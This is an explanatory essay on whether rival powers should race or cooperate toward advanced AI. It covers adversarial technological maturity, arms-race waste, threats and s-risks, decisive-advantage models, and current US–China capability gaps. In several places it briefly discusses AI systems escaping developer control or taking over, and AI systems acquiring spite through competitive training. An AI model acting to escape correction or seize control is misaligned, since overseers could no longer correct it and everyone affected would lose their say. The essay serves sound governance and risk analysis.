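# Racing or cooperating before advanced AI, and the risk of a permanently hostile future

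## The question and its terms

Whether to race or cooperate before advanced AI arrives is a question in AI governance and the study of humanity's long-run future. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work people do, including AI research. Other writers use the terms AGI or transformative AI, or superintelligence for systems far more capable than people. The worry is that several hostile powers could all develop advanced AI and go on to reach the limits of technology, and that their conflict would then waste or ruin most of the future's potential. Some people conclude that one government or coalition should develop advanced AI first and use its lead to prevent this. Others expect that attempt to cause accidents, war or tyranny, and would prefer that the rivals slow down together.

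In a hypothetical case, two powers, A and B, distrust each other, and both have nuclear weapons. A's AI systems are about a year ahead of B's. A's advisers think that the next generation of systems will take over most AI research, after which A's lead could grow much larger. A can skip some safety tests, reach advanced AI first and use it to stop B from catching up. The gain from doing so is A's pre-emptive advantage. Or A can offer to slow down if B does the same, with verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other keeps the agreement. If A races ahead, it may lose control of its own systems, or B may attack while it still can. If A makes an agreement, B may cheat and catch up. And if A's one-year lead turns out to matter little, both powers may end up with the most advanced technology possible and still be enemies.

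Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised nearly this question in a footnote to *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). He imagined one government or alliance reaching advanced AI well ahead of everyone else and using its head start wisely enough to avert the hostile outcome. He added that failing to compete well could make that outcome more likely. He did not say how probable either scenario was.

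### Technological maturity and its hostile form

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines technological maturity as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run emulated brains and wholly artificial minds. Bostrom counts a civilisation as mature once it could develop such technologies quickly and easily if it chose to, so a society of superintelligent machines that could invent them quickly would already qualify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, holds that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If so, maturity in Bostrom's sense might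 come fairly soon after advanced AI, and A and B might still have much the same governments and grudges when they reach it.

Maturity refers only to what a civilisation can do, not to how many powers have the capability or how they get on. Adversarial technological maturity is the case in which two or more powers reach maturity, remain hostile and have no reliable way to settle their disputes. Two mature powers that loathe each other fall outside this definition if they have divided the solar system under a treaty that each can check and enforce.

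Karnofsky's post uses the phrase for a slightly wider situation, in which highly advanced technology already exists, probably thanks to AI, and coalitions are vying for influence over the world. Nine years earlier, Bostrom had described something similar under another name. He imagined a mature civilisation in which humanity splits into competing factions, perhaps permanently, and he called the decline that follows "ephemeral realization" because the good period at the start does not last.

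Karnofsky's footnote distinguishes adversarial maturity from competition over AI today. His "competition" frame is a strategy for the years before advanced AI that focuses on who develops it first. His "caution" frame focuses on how the transition happens, and above all on avoiding haste. Adversarial maturity is a state of the world that may or may not follow the transition. A power could compete hard now to avoid that state, or could bring it about by competing.

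### Four long-run outcomes

Four outcomes are at stake in A's choice.

| Outcome | How A and B might arrive there | Nearest category in Bostrom | Nearest category in Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful maturity | They settle their disputes and can enforce the settlement, or one power leads and shares what it gains | None of his classes of existential risk, provided the peace goes to good use | "Negotiation and governance" or "Reflection" |
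| Adversarial maturity | Both reach the limits of technology as enemies | Flawed realization, of the ephemeral kind | Adversarial Technological Maturity |
| Domination by one power that rules badly | One of them wins for good and governs for the benefit of a few | Flawed realization, or permanent stagnation if the regime blocks new technology | A bad state to which Adversarial Technological Maturity can lead |
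| Catastrophe before maturity | War or an accident kills everyone, or AI systems escape control | Human extinction; some machine takeovers count as flawed realization | Misaligned AI, for loss of control |

Loss of control, in the last row, means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them any longer. It is hard to classify in Bostrom's scheme because he defines "humanity" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth. By his definitions, machines that pushed people aside and filled the galaxy would have brought humanity to maturity, though perhaps in a dismal form. For A and B, it matters more that people lose their say before either power reaches maturity, and after that neither a lead nor a treaty helps them.

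Karnofsky treats permanent control by a single person as one of the bad states that adversarial maturity could lead to. Bad domination has its own row here because A, by racing to be first, may prevent a standoff but create a tyranny. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post that lists ways AI could go badly, similarly separates loss of control from the concentration of power among a few people.

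A peaceful future could still be a bad one. One of Bostrom's examples is a wealthy civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. The four outcomes also do not cover every possibility, since A and B might both stall permanently far below maturity. Bostrom thinks the present speed of technological change makes such a plateau look less imminent.

Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst of the outcomes he considers, followed by adversarial maturity. He ranks negotiated arrangements second best and a long period of reflection best, in which the world puts off irreversible steps while people work out what they want. He allows exceptions. For example, adversarial maturity could be worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering. Suppose this ranking is roughly right, and that racing moves some probability from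 peaceful maturity to loss of control and some from adversarial to peaceful maturity. Each percentage point moved to loss of control then does more harm than each point moved to peaceful maturity does good. Racing therefore leaves A no worse off only if it reduces the probability of adversarial maturity by more than it increases the probability of loss of control.

### Leads, singletons and lock-in

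A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Mateusz, a writer at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, traces the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the standard is "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what meets this standard changes over time, since a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also require much more than the power to destroy.

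The American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945 is a disputed example. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and then quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would probably have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. Both agreed that the history is hard to judge. A's one-year lead is similarly hard to judge in advance, because its value depends on what A can do with a year.

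A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-maker. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces would all qualify, but an Earth government with independent space colonies within reach would not. Because the definition is broad, both of A's options can end in a singleton. A might conquer B, or A and B might bind themselves to a joint authority that neither can defy. The debate between racing and cooperating is therefore largely about how a singleton should form and who should have a say in it. Bostrom sees the main danger as the lack of any outside check. Other states may overtake a state that goes bad or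 take in its emigrants, but nothing outside a singleton could do this, so the whole civilisation would go bad with it.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard to change once it exists. Bostrom suggests that a regime might make itself impossible to overthrow through ubiquitous surveillance and the chemical manipulation of people's brains. Lock-in can also preserve something good. For example, many people would welcome a peace between A and B that neither could break.

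Racing means developing AI as fast as possible in order to be first, and giving up some safety to do so. A large AI budget alone does not count as racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Mateusz). Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Karnofsky's examples include discouraging governments and investors from pouring money into AI research. He expects the extra time to help with alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and with building trust between states.

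One power can race first and slow down later. Karnofsky mentions people who favour caution but want to move fast now, so that one country gains a clear enough lead to take its time later. In that case, A would widen its one-year lead and then use it to run the tests it had skipped.

### The argument for being first

The case for A pressing on rests on five claims, and each of them can fail while the other four hold.

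1. *Hostile maturity is bad.* If A and B would come to terms anyway once they had mature technology, A has little to prevent. Bostrom himself thinks it perhaps unlikely that war between major powers would go on for ever, since a treaty or a conquest could end it.
2. *A lead can last.* B may copy or steal A's methods, or find its own way to the same place a few months later. A has then paid the price of the race and still faces an equal.
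3. *The leader would use its lead well.* A might set up a tyranny. It might also hold back: Mateusz points out that the United States did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s, when it could have tried to keep its rival from catching up. A lead that nobody uses may simply run out.
4. *The race does not cause a worse disaster on the way.* Haste could cost A the control of its own systems. B could launch a preventive attack, which is war or sabotage begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses both dangers.
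5. *No cooperative route does as well.* A race with good prospects would still be the wrong choice if an agreement had better ones. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller or when states doubt that superintelligence is possible. On the other side, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* has Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, rejecting the idea that everyone in the race secretly wishes to slow down.

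Mateusz similarly divides the American case for racing into four theses: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage; that the United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment; that American supremacy would be good; and that racing remains the best bet even after rivals react. He observes that debates usually address only the last thesis and take the rest for granted. His theses cover roughly the same ground as the claims about a lasting lead, good use, disasters on the way and cooperative alternatives. None of them concerns hostile maturity, because the goal in the argument he examines is for American values to prevail. Someone who cares only about avoiding a permanently hostile future would be content for B to lead if B were the more likely of the two to rule well and share power.

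The five claims can fail separately, but they are not independent. If everyone believes that advanced AI will be decisive, A has more reason to expect a lasting lead, and B has more reason to attack before A gets it. Mateusz credits this point to Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the race also imply its dangers. Estimating the chance that all five claims hold therefore means multiplying the probability of each claim given the ones before it. If each of those probabilities were 80%, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That figure is only an illustration, and even a true one-in-three chance would not by itself rule out racing, because seeking terms also requires B to accept, the inspectors to see enough, and the agreement to last until the safety work is done.

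The consequences also depend on which claim is false. If hostile maturity would have been tolerable, A has taken a needless risk but may still survive it. If the lead does not last, A and B end up where they would have been without the race, probably with more weapons and less trust. If the leader rules badly, the world falls under bad domination, possibly permanently. If the race ends in extinction or loss of control, the truth of the other claims no longer matters.

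## Why hostile powers with mature technology could make the long run bad

A's case for racing depends on hostile maturity being bad enough to justify taking a risk to prevent it. This is not obvious, because two powers that can build almost anything physics allows would be extremely rich and might leave each other alone. There are three main reasons to think they would not. Competition could push both into ways of life that neither wanted. Threats between them could end in deliberate harm on a vast scale. They could also spend much of their wealth guarding against each other and grabbing territory.

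### Selection by competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The relevant preferences are those of the people who held power before the competition began, since later generations may adapt to the result and like it. A compromise that leaves everybody slightly dissatisfied does not count, and neither does competition that people set up for a purpose, such as an election.

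Assadi's historical example is agriculture. Farming yields more food than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he concedes that hunter-gatherers left no memoirs about this and calls his account a plausible big picture.

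Something similar could happen to A and B. Suppose A's citizens want human judges to review every important decision a machine makes, and the reviews leave A's output 5% below B's. A can accept being weaker than an enemy, or it can drop the judges. It then faces the same choice over holidays, the care of animals, and anything else that lowers output. B faces the same choice whenever A is the first to find a way to produce more.

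Countries today keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage, which seems to contradict the claim that competition eliminates such practices. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. People today live far above subsistence, but if economic growth eventually stops while population keeps growing, that surplus will disappear. Technology also changes so fast now that a practice that gives an advantage with one technology has little time to spread before the next technology replaces it. Once technology matures, it stops changing, and advantageous practices have enough time to spread.

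Digital minds could make the process much faster, since their owners could copy and edit them at will. Owners would make more copies of the minds that work hardest, and traits that do not help with work might disappear. Assadi cites Bostrom's extreme case, in which such minds stop being conscious because consciousness brings no economic benefit.

Assadi says all this is speculative, and he leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. Competition produced much of what people value today. He argues only that surviving and being good are different properties, so a future shaped by survival alone could fall far short of the best one possible.

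He sees three ways to prevent it. A world government could ban practices that pay in competition but that nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central ruler. Assadi mentions the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and policed the rotation themselves. Or defence could have such an advantage over attack that each group could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, its probability is at least

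P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept a probability of at least 21%, provided humanity does not go extinct or lose power to AI first. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi gives none of his own.

The analogy with agriculture is weaker for two powers than for many. Farming spread among many communities that had no way to decide together. A and B could agree to keep their judges if each could be sure that the other was keeping its own.

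### Threats and conflict

Wars usually leave both sides worse off than some settlement they could have reached beforehand. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a war for it, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. A can expect 50 from a war and B can expect 30, so both would do better with any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why two rational powers might still fight.

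One explanation is private information. Suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 85%. A then wants at least 75 of the 100 at stake, but B doesn't know about the weapon and still wants at least 30, so no division satisfies both. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then learn how to counter it. Assadi notes that the United States could find it hard to prove that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack without weakening that ability. If A only claims to be strong, B has reason to doubt it, because a weak A would make the same claim.

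The other explanation is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose both sides agree that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and A takes 60% of the territory in a settlement. The extra land makes A stronger, so it may later demand more. No court can hold A to the bargain, so B may refuse to settle.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering, lists both problems and three others in a 2021 overview of its work on conflict between AI systems. An agent may misread what another has done and punish a breach that never happened. Two agents may make commitments that clash, like drivers heading towards each other who have both sworn not to swerve. And some agents may have no interest in agreement, or may want to do harm. All but the last of these problems could cause a war between AI systems that faithfully serve A and B, so solving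 alignment would not remove the danger.

The group also describes an experiment on clashing commitments. Its researchers trained players with a learning algorithm called LOLA, then paired players from separate training runs in two games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. In the other, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The separately trained players often reached results in the concert game that were worse for both than an available alternative, but they did not have this problem in the prisoner's dilemma. The games and players are too simple to show how often powerful systems would fight. The experiment does show that players who cooperate well with a familiar partner may not do so with a stranger when several fair bargains are possible.

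Clashing commitments matter most when one side makes threats. Suppose B cares about the welfare of digital minds and A does not. A threatens to create a great many of them and make them suffer unless B gives up territory. B has already committed never to give in, because giving in invites more threats. A then carries out the threat so that others will believe its next one. Neither side wanted the suffering for its own sake, and with mature technology the number of victims could be astronomical.

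Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". They can arise as an unintended by-product of a large project or from a taste for cruelty. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that competition may create such a taste. Evolution seems to have given some humans a liking for punishment and spite because these helped their ancestors win disputes or outdo rivals, and AI systems that train against one another might acquire something similar.

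No one has a good estimate of how likely this is. The Center on Long-Term Risk assumes that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to deserve attention and acknowledges that some very smart people disagree. DiGiovanni judges the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction and notes that philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer. The argument for worrying about threats therefore rests much more on how bad the outcome would be than on its probability.

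### Waste

Even if A and B never fight or threaten each other, they may still spend heavily on arms. Suppose each produces 100 a year and they dispute territory that yields another 80. Each holds a share of the territory equal to its share of all arms. If A spends *a* on arms and B spends *b*, A ends the year with

100 − *a* + 80 × *a*/(*a* + *b*).

B's result has the same form. When both spend 20, spending one more unit on arms wins territory worth exactly one unit, so neither side gains by changing its spending alone.

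| A spends | B spends | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 135 | 135 |
| 5 | 20 | 111 | 144 |
| 5 | 15 | 115 | 145 |

A and B can both see that their arms spending is wasteful and still be unable to stop it. If both cut spending from 20 to 5, each still has half the arms and half the territory, and together they save 30 a year. But if A cuts alone, it ends up 9 worse off, and if both have promised to spend 5, B gains 10 by secretly spending 15.

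Greater wealth would not reduce the share that the powers lose to arms. If the economies and the territory all became a million times as valuable, the arms budgets would grow by the same factor. In this example the powers lose about a seventh of everything they have, which is serious but hardly ruins the future. The share would be larger if more were at stake. If there were no disputed territory and arms instead decided who got whatever remained of both economies, each power would spend 50, and half of all output would go on arms. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that conflict could waste enough for civilisation to fall well short of its potential.

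Space could bring a different kind of waste. Assadi points out in his interview that nothing travels faster than light, so whoever reaches a region first may keep a lasting advantage there. Settlers who put everything into speed and copying themselves would get ahead of those who stopped to build something worthwhile, and over time the fast settlers' descendants would hold more and more of the frontier. In a scenario Assadi takes from the economist Robin Hanson, agents who mainly want to reproduce end up dominating the universe. A and B might both regret sending out such settlers, but each would have reason to send them before the other did. A treaty dividing up space in advance would prevent this if both sides kept it.

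### Trade and better bargaining

By definition, powers in adversarial maturity have no reliable way to settle their disputes. If mature agents would bargain well, this state is therefore unlikely or would not last, but how bad it would be while it lasted is a separate question.

Mature technology may improve bargaining. Assadi suggests that cryptographic proofs might let a state prove how strong it is without revealing anything else, and that reliable lie detectors might let leaders show how determined they are. States could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty. They might also build robots together to enforce it.

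Each of these tools is open to sabotage. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look legitimate to expert readers but secretly accept fake warheads. The winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such tricks by reading one another's code. Assadi is not convinced, because a neural network's inner workings may be about as hard to read as a brain's.

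The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that very intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, but doubts that intelligence is enough. Rivals have reason to hide what they know, and the evidence may fit many different predictions of what an opponent will do. The first AI systems might also adopt bargaining habits that their successors cannot undo. One of the group's proposals is the surrogate goal. An agent, B, would adopt an extra goal, such as that nobody press a certain harmless button, and treat it exactly as it treats its other goals. A rival, A, would then threaten to press the button, and if the threat failed, A would only press it. This works only if A can see that B's new goal is genuine and that B treats threats against it like any others.

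Wealth might make the powers less inclined to fight. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who says prosperity makes a neighbour more worth robbing but also makes people more satisfied with what they have. Garfinkel's evidence suggests that the second effect is stronger. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in its "Better Futures" series, gives a reason for doubt. Very rich people soon satisfy their ordinary wants, leaving only those that have no limit. Somebody might value the thousandth galaxy as much as the first, perhaps to own it or to cover it in shrines to themselves. Assadi also thinks the calming effect depends on a feature of present-day human psychology that could change.

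Forethought is nevertheless hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar society, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Superintelligent AI might make contracts that nobody can break, and it could search for such bargains with very little effort.

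Trade works much less well between groups that each want as much as possible of the same resources for different purposes. Forethought gives the example of two people who value worship but disagree about which god. Either could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with the other. Long-standing enemies may well be in this position, particularly if each mainly wants to outdo the other.

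Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* treats threats as a serious danger to this hopeful picture. On moral views that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, most of the future's value could be lost even if a small fraction of resources went into carrying out threats. Decent groups may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they own to extortion. A law against threats might not solve the problem, because it is unclear whether every party would accept it or whether it would last. If nobody prevents threats, the paper concludes, the future could turn out worse than nothing.

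Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth. Little public writing on them exists, partly because researchers fear that discussing threats could encourage them. William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, expects the creation of bad things, such as suffering, to be less common than missed chances to create good ones. He therefore suspects that improving good futures deserves more effort than preventing s-risks, though he is far from certain.

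### Defence across large distances

If defence were strong enough, A and B would not need to agree on anything. A could keep its judges and its holidays, and B could not stop it. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time no farmers could reach them by sea. A power might compete hard at first, then turn to what it values once it was safe.

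Space may similarly favour the defender. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. But A and B begin on the same planet, and these distances protect them only if they first survive as neighbours and spread out. They would also have to give up consumption now for security in the very distant future. DiGiovanni adds that distance makes coordination harder, so civilisations that spread before agreeing on anything might never reach an agreement.

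Nobody knows whether mature technology will favour attack or defence. Assadi notes that North Korea, with about a twentieth of South Korea's output, has far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can bombard Seoul with artillery. A poor power can therefore deter a much richer one. But if only one nuclear power learned to shoot down missiles, that defence might let it conquer the others.

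### Several powers as a check on tyranny

A world of hostile powers with mature technology has one possible advantage over rule by a single power, which is that nobody controls everything. Assadi warns that steps towards a world government also raise the risk of a global tyranny that nothing outside it could check. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks such a regime might last because its rulers would see no other country with a better way of life, and because stagnation could make their hold more secure. Two hostile powers that arm heavily but leave their people some freedom could be better than that.

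Forethought likewise sees concentrated power as an obstacle to a good future, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right moral view. But having several powers helps only if they can trade. MacAskill sees no reason why people with the right values would be more likely to win a contest of force, and he expects a future without trade and compromise to have low value.

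### Offence, defence and binding promises

Whether A and B could live with each other depends largely on the balance between offence and defence and on whether they can make binding promises. Stronger defence or binding promises could each cut the waste in the arms example. Suppose extra arms take little ground from a defender, so that the territory divides in proportion to the fourth root of each side's spending. A power that spends 5 against 20 then keeps about 41% of the territory instead of 20%. Each power now does best by spending 5, even without a treaty, and together they save 30 a year. If attack stays as easy as before, A and B can save the same amount by binding themselves to spend 5 each.

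Threats are harder to deal with. Strong defences would not stop A from tormenting minds it had created inside its own borders. Binding promises could make matters worse, because a power that can bind itself to a treaty can also bind itself to carry out a threat. A and B would therefore have to renounce threats, in a way both could check, before either had committed to one. Otherwise, strong defences may preserve their independence but still leave each able to extort the other.

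## Whether the first to build advanced AI would gain lasting control

Even if hostile maturity is worth preventing, A gains little by reaching advanced AI first unless its lead lasts long enough to change what B can do. Advanced AI might spread as earlier technologies did, with B investing, copying what it can and eventually catching up. The main uncertainty would then be how long that takes. Alternatively, A might use its AI to build better AI or to grow richer, widening the gap until B cannot close it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, presents a mathematical model that can produce either result.

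### Leads that fade and leads that grow

Sytsma defines a first-mover advantage as a temporary head start. With a decisive economic advantage, the leader's gains lead to further gains, and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. A small head start can become decisive and a large one can fade, depending on whether the forces that widen the gap are stronger than those that close it.

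In the simplest version of the model, chips are plentiful and two gaps matter. Let *q* be the gap between A and B in the quality of their AI, and *u* the gap in how widely their economies use it. Once the head start is over, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

change in *q* = *b* × *u* − *m* × *q*

change in *u* = *r* × *q* − *n* × *u*

Here *m* and *n* measure how quickly B catches up in quality and in use, *b* measures how much A learns from using AI more widely, and *r* measures how much having better AI widens A's use of it. If *m* and *n* are positive, A's lead grows when *b* × *r* is greater than *m* × *n* and fades when it is smaller. For example, *m* and *n* are both 0.2 if the gaps in quality and use would each halve on their own in about three and a half years. A's lead then fades if *b* and *r* are both 0.1, but grows if they are both 0.3.

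If better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, *m* can become negative, and A's lead then grows however weak the other effects are. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. A shortage of chips limits how widely A can use its AI, but A can spend its extra income on more chips and data centres than B can afford, so the shortage may hold B back for much longer than it does A.

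Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values for these and other unknowns. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of them. In about half, A's income reached 100 times B's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was widening but still small, with A about 30% richer on average. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of simulations with a hundredfold gap from about 42% to 60%, but hardly changed the share in which the gap tended to close.

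These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew each unknown from a wide range, and five-eighths of the range for *m* is negative, so most runs had an intelligence explosion built in from the start. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only about one in twenty of the other runs produced a gap that large. The model also keeps the rates constant, although copying might get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that easier copying would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The model leaves out alliances, war and loss of control.

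Even with an intelligence explosion, A took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich as B, which gives B time to respond. Sytsma tested what happens if B starts to obstruct A's access to chips and supply chains once A is five times as rich. Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one, but with an intelligence explosion, it prevented only about 12%. B therefore has good reason to act early, perhaps by force.

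### From a lead to domination

Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce anyone. To control what a rival does, the leader needs its AI to speed up AI research, the faster research to widen its lead, and the wider lead to bring military or economic power. It must then use that power to stop the rival. Any of these steps could fail.

Limits on chips and electricity could slow the research. Suppose A's researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, the research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. AI that also chose better experiments would speed it up more, but A would still need chips to run them.

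Theft or imitation could stop the gap from widening. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copied the file would give B a system as good as A's overnight. But B would have only its own chips to run it on. If A had ten times as many chips, it could still run ten times as many copies.

Turning better AI into power also takes time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, considers a world in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, A would have sensors that nobody had expected until the next century, and might be able to find submarines that B had designed to stay hidden for decades. But A would still have to build the sensors, put them in the sea and train people to use them. If a weapon normally takes four years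 to design and four to build, designing it 16 times as fast cuts the total from eight years to just over four. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

A's last step is to stop B, which has nuclear weapons. Suppose B has 300 warheads and A's first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To raise that to 95%, A would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each warhead. The warheads' fates may not be independent, though. An attack that disabled B's command system could stop every warhead at once, and missile defences might deal with a few survivors. A would have to be very sure of such methods before relying on them, and it could not test them fully in advance.

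### The arithmetic of a lead

The same lead in months can mean very different gaps in capability. If capability doubles every *d* months and B follows the same path *L* months behind A, then A's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times B's.

| A's lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.4 | 128 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

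Suppose A is four months ahead of B and capability doubles every four months, so A is twice as capable. If A's research speeds up so that capability doubles every month, A will be 16 times as capable as B within four months, even though its lead is still four months. Once progress slows to one doubling a year, the ratio falls to 1.3. A may therefore have a very large advantage only while progress is at its fastest. To keep control after that, A must use that time to stop B or take something B cannot take back.

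These figures are ratios of AI capability, not of power. "Capability" here might mean the length of task an AI can complete or the computing power used to train it. Doubling either doesn't double A's navy or its chance of winning a war. Even with AI 16 times as capable as B's, A might be unable to find all of B's submarines.

A small difference in capability can also matter a great deal. Pruet and colleagues give an example from war planning. If A's AI can see ten moves ahead and B's only eight, A can set traps that look attractive to B until the ninth move. They regard it as an open question whether more computing power would bring abrupt advantages like this one or gradual ones.

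Governments have no agreed figure for how long a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

### How large leads are now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. At the end of November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and pointed to export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on copying. These figures may understate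 the American lead because they depend on release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

Other measures make the gap look tiny. War on the Rocks cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a gap of 2.7% on Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers, down from 17% in 2023. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% in October. These percentages mean little because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing which model wins. If the best model is rated about 1,500, a 2.7% gap means users prefer its answers about 56% of the time. That rate doesn't show how long the weaker model's developer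 would need to catch up.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Its *Open-weight models* also lists estimates of about three months from October 2025 and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. If A's lead over the public is only a few months, B can get a fairly recent system without spying on anyone, as long as some developer near the frontier keeps releasing its weights.

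The gap in computing power is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made there. Epoch expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. In November, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

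American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, help maintain this difference, but some chips still get through. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. B may gather enough chips to train one excellent model but still have too few to run it for millions of users or to try many new ideas.

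ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half months, half of that lead, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

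Anthropic similarly says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little computing power, and that they keep up through distillation and gaps in the export controls. As an American competitor, it has an interest in stricter rules. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is widely accepted in the industry. Chinese developers have also made advances of their own. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan described a DeepSeek method that reduces the computation needed for attention, the part of a model that relates the words in a text to one another. Other Chinese companies have adopted the method.

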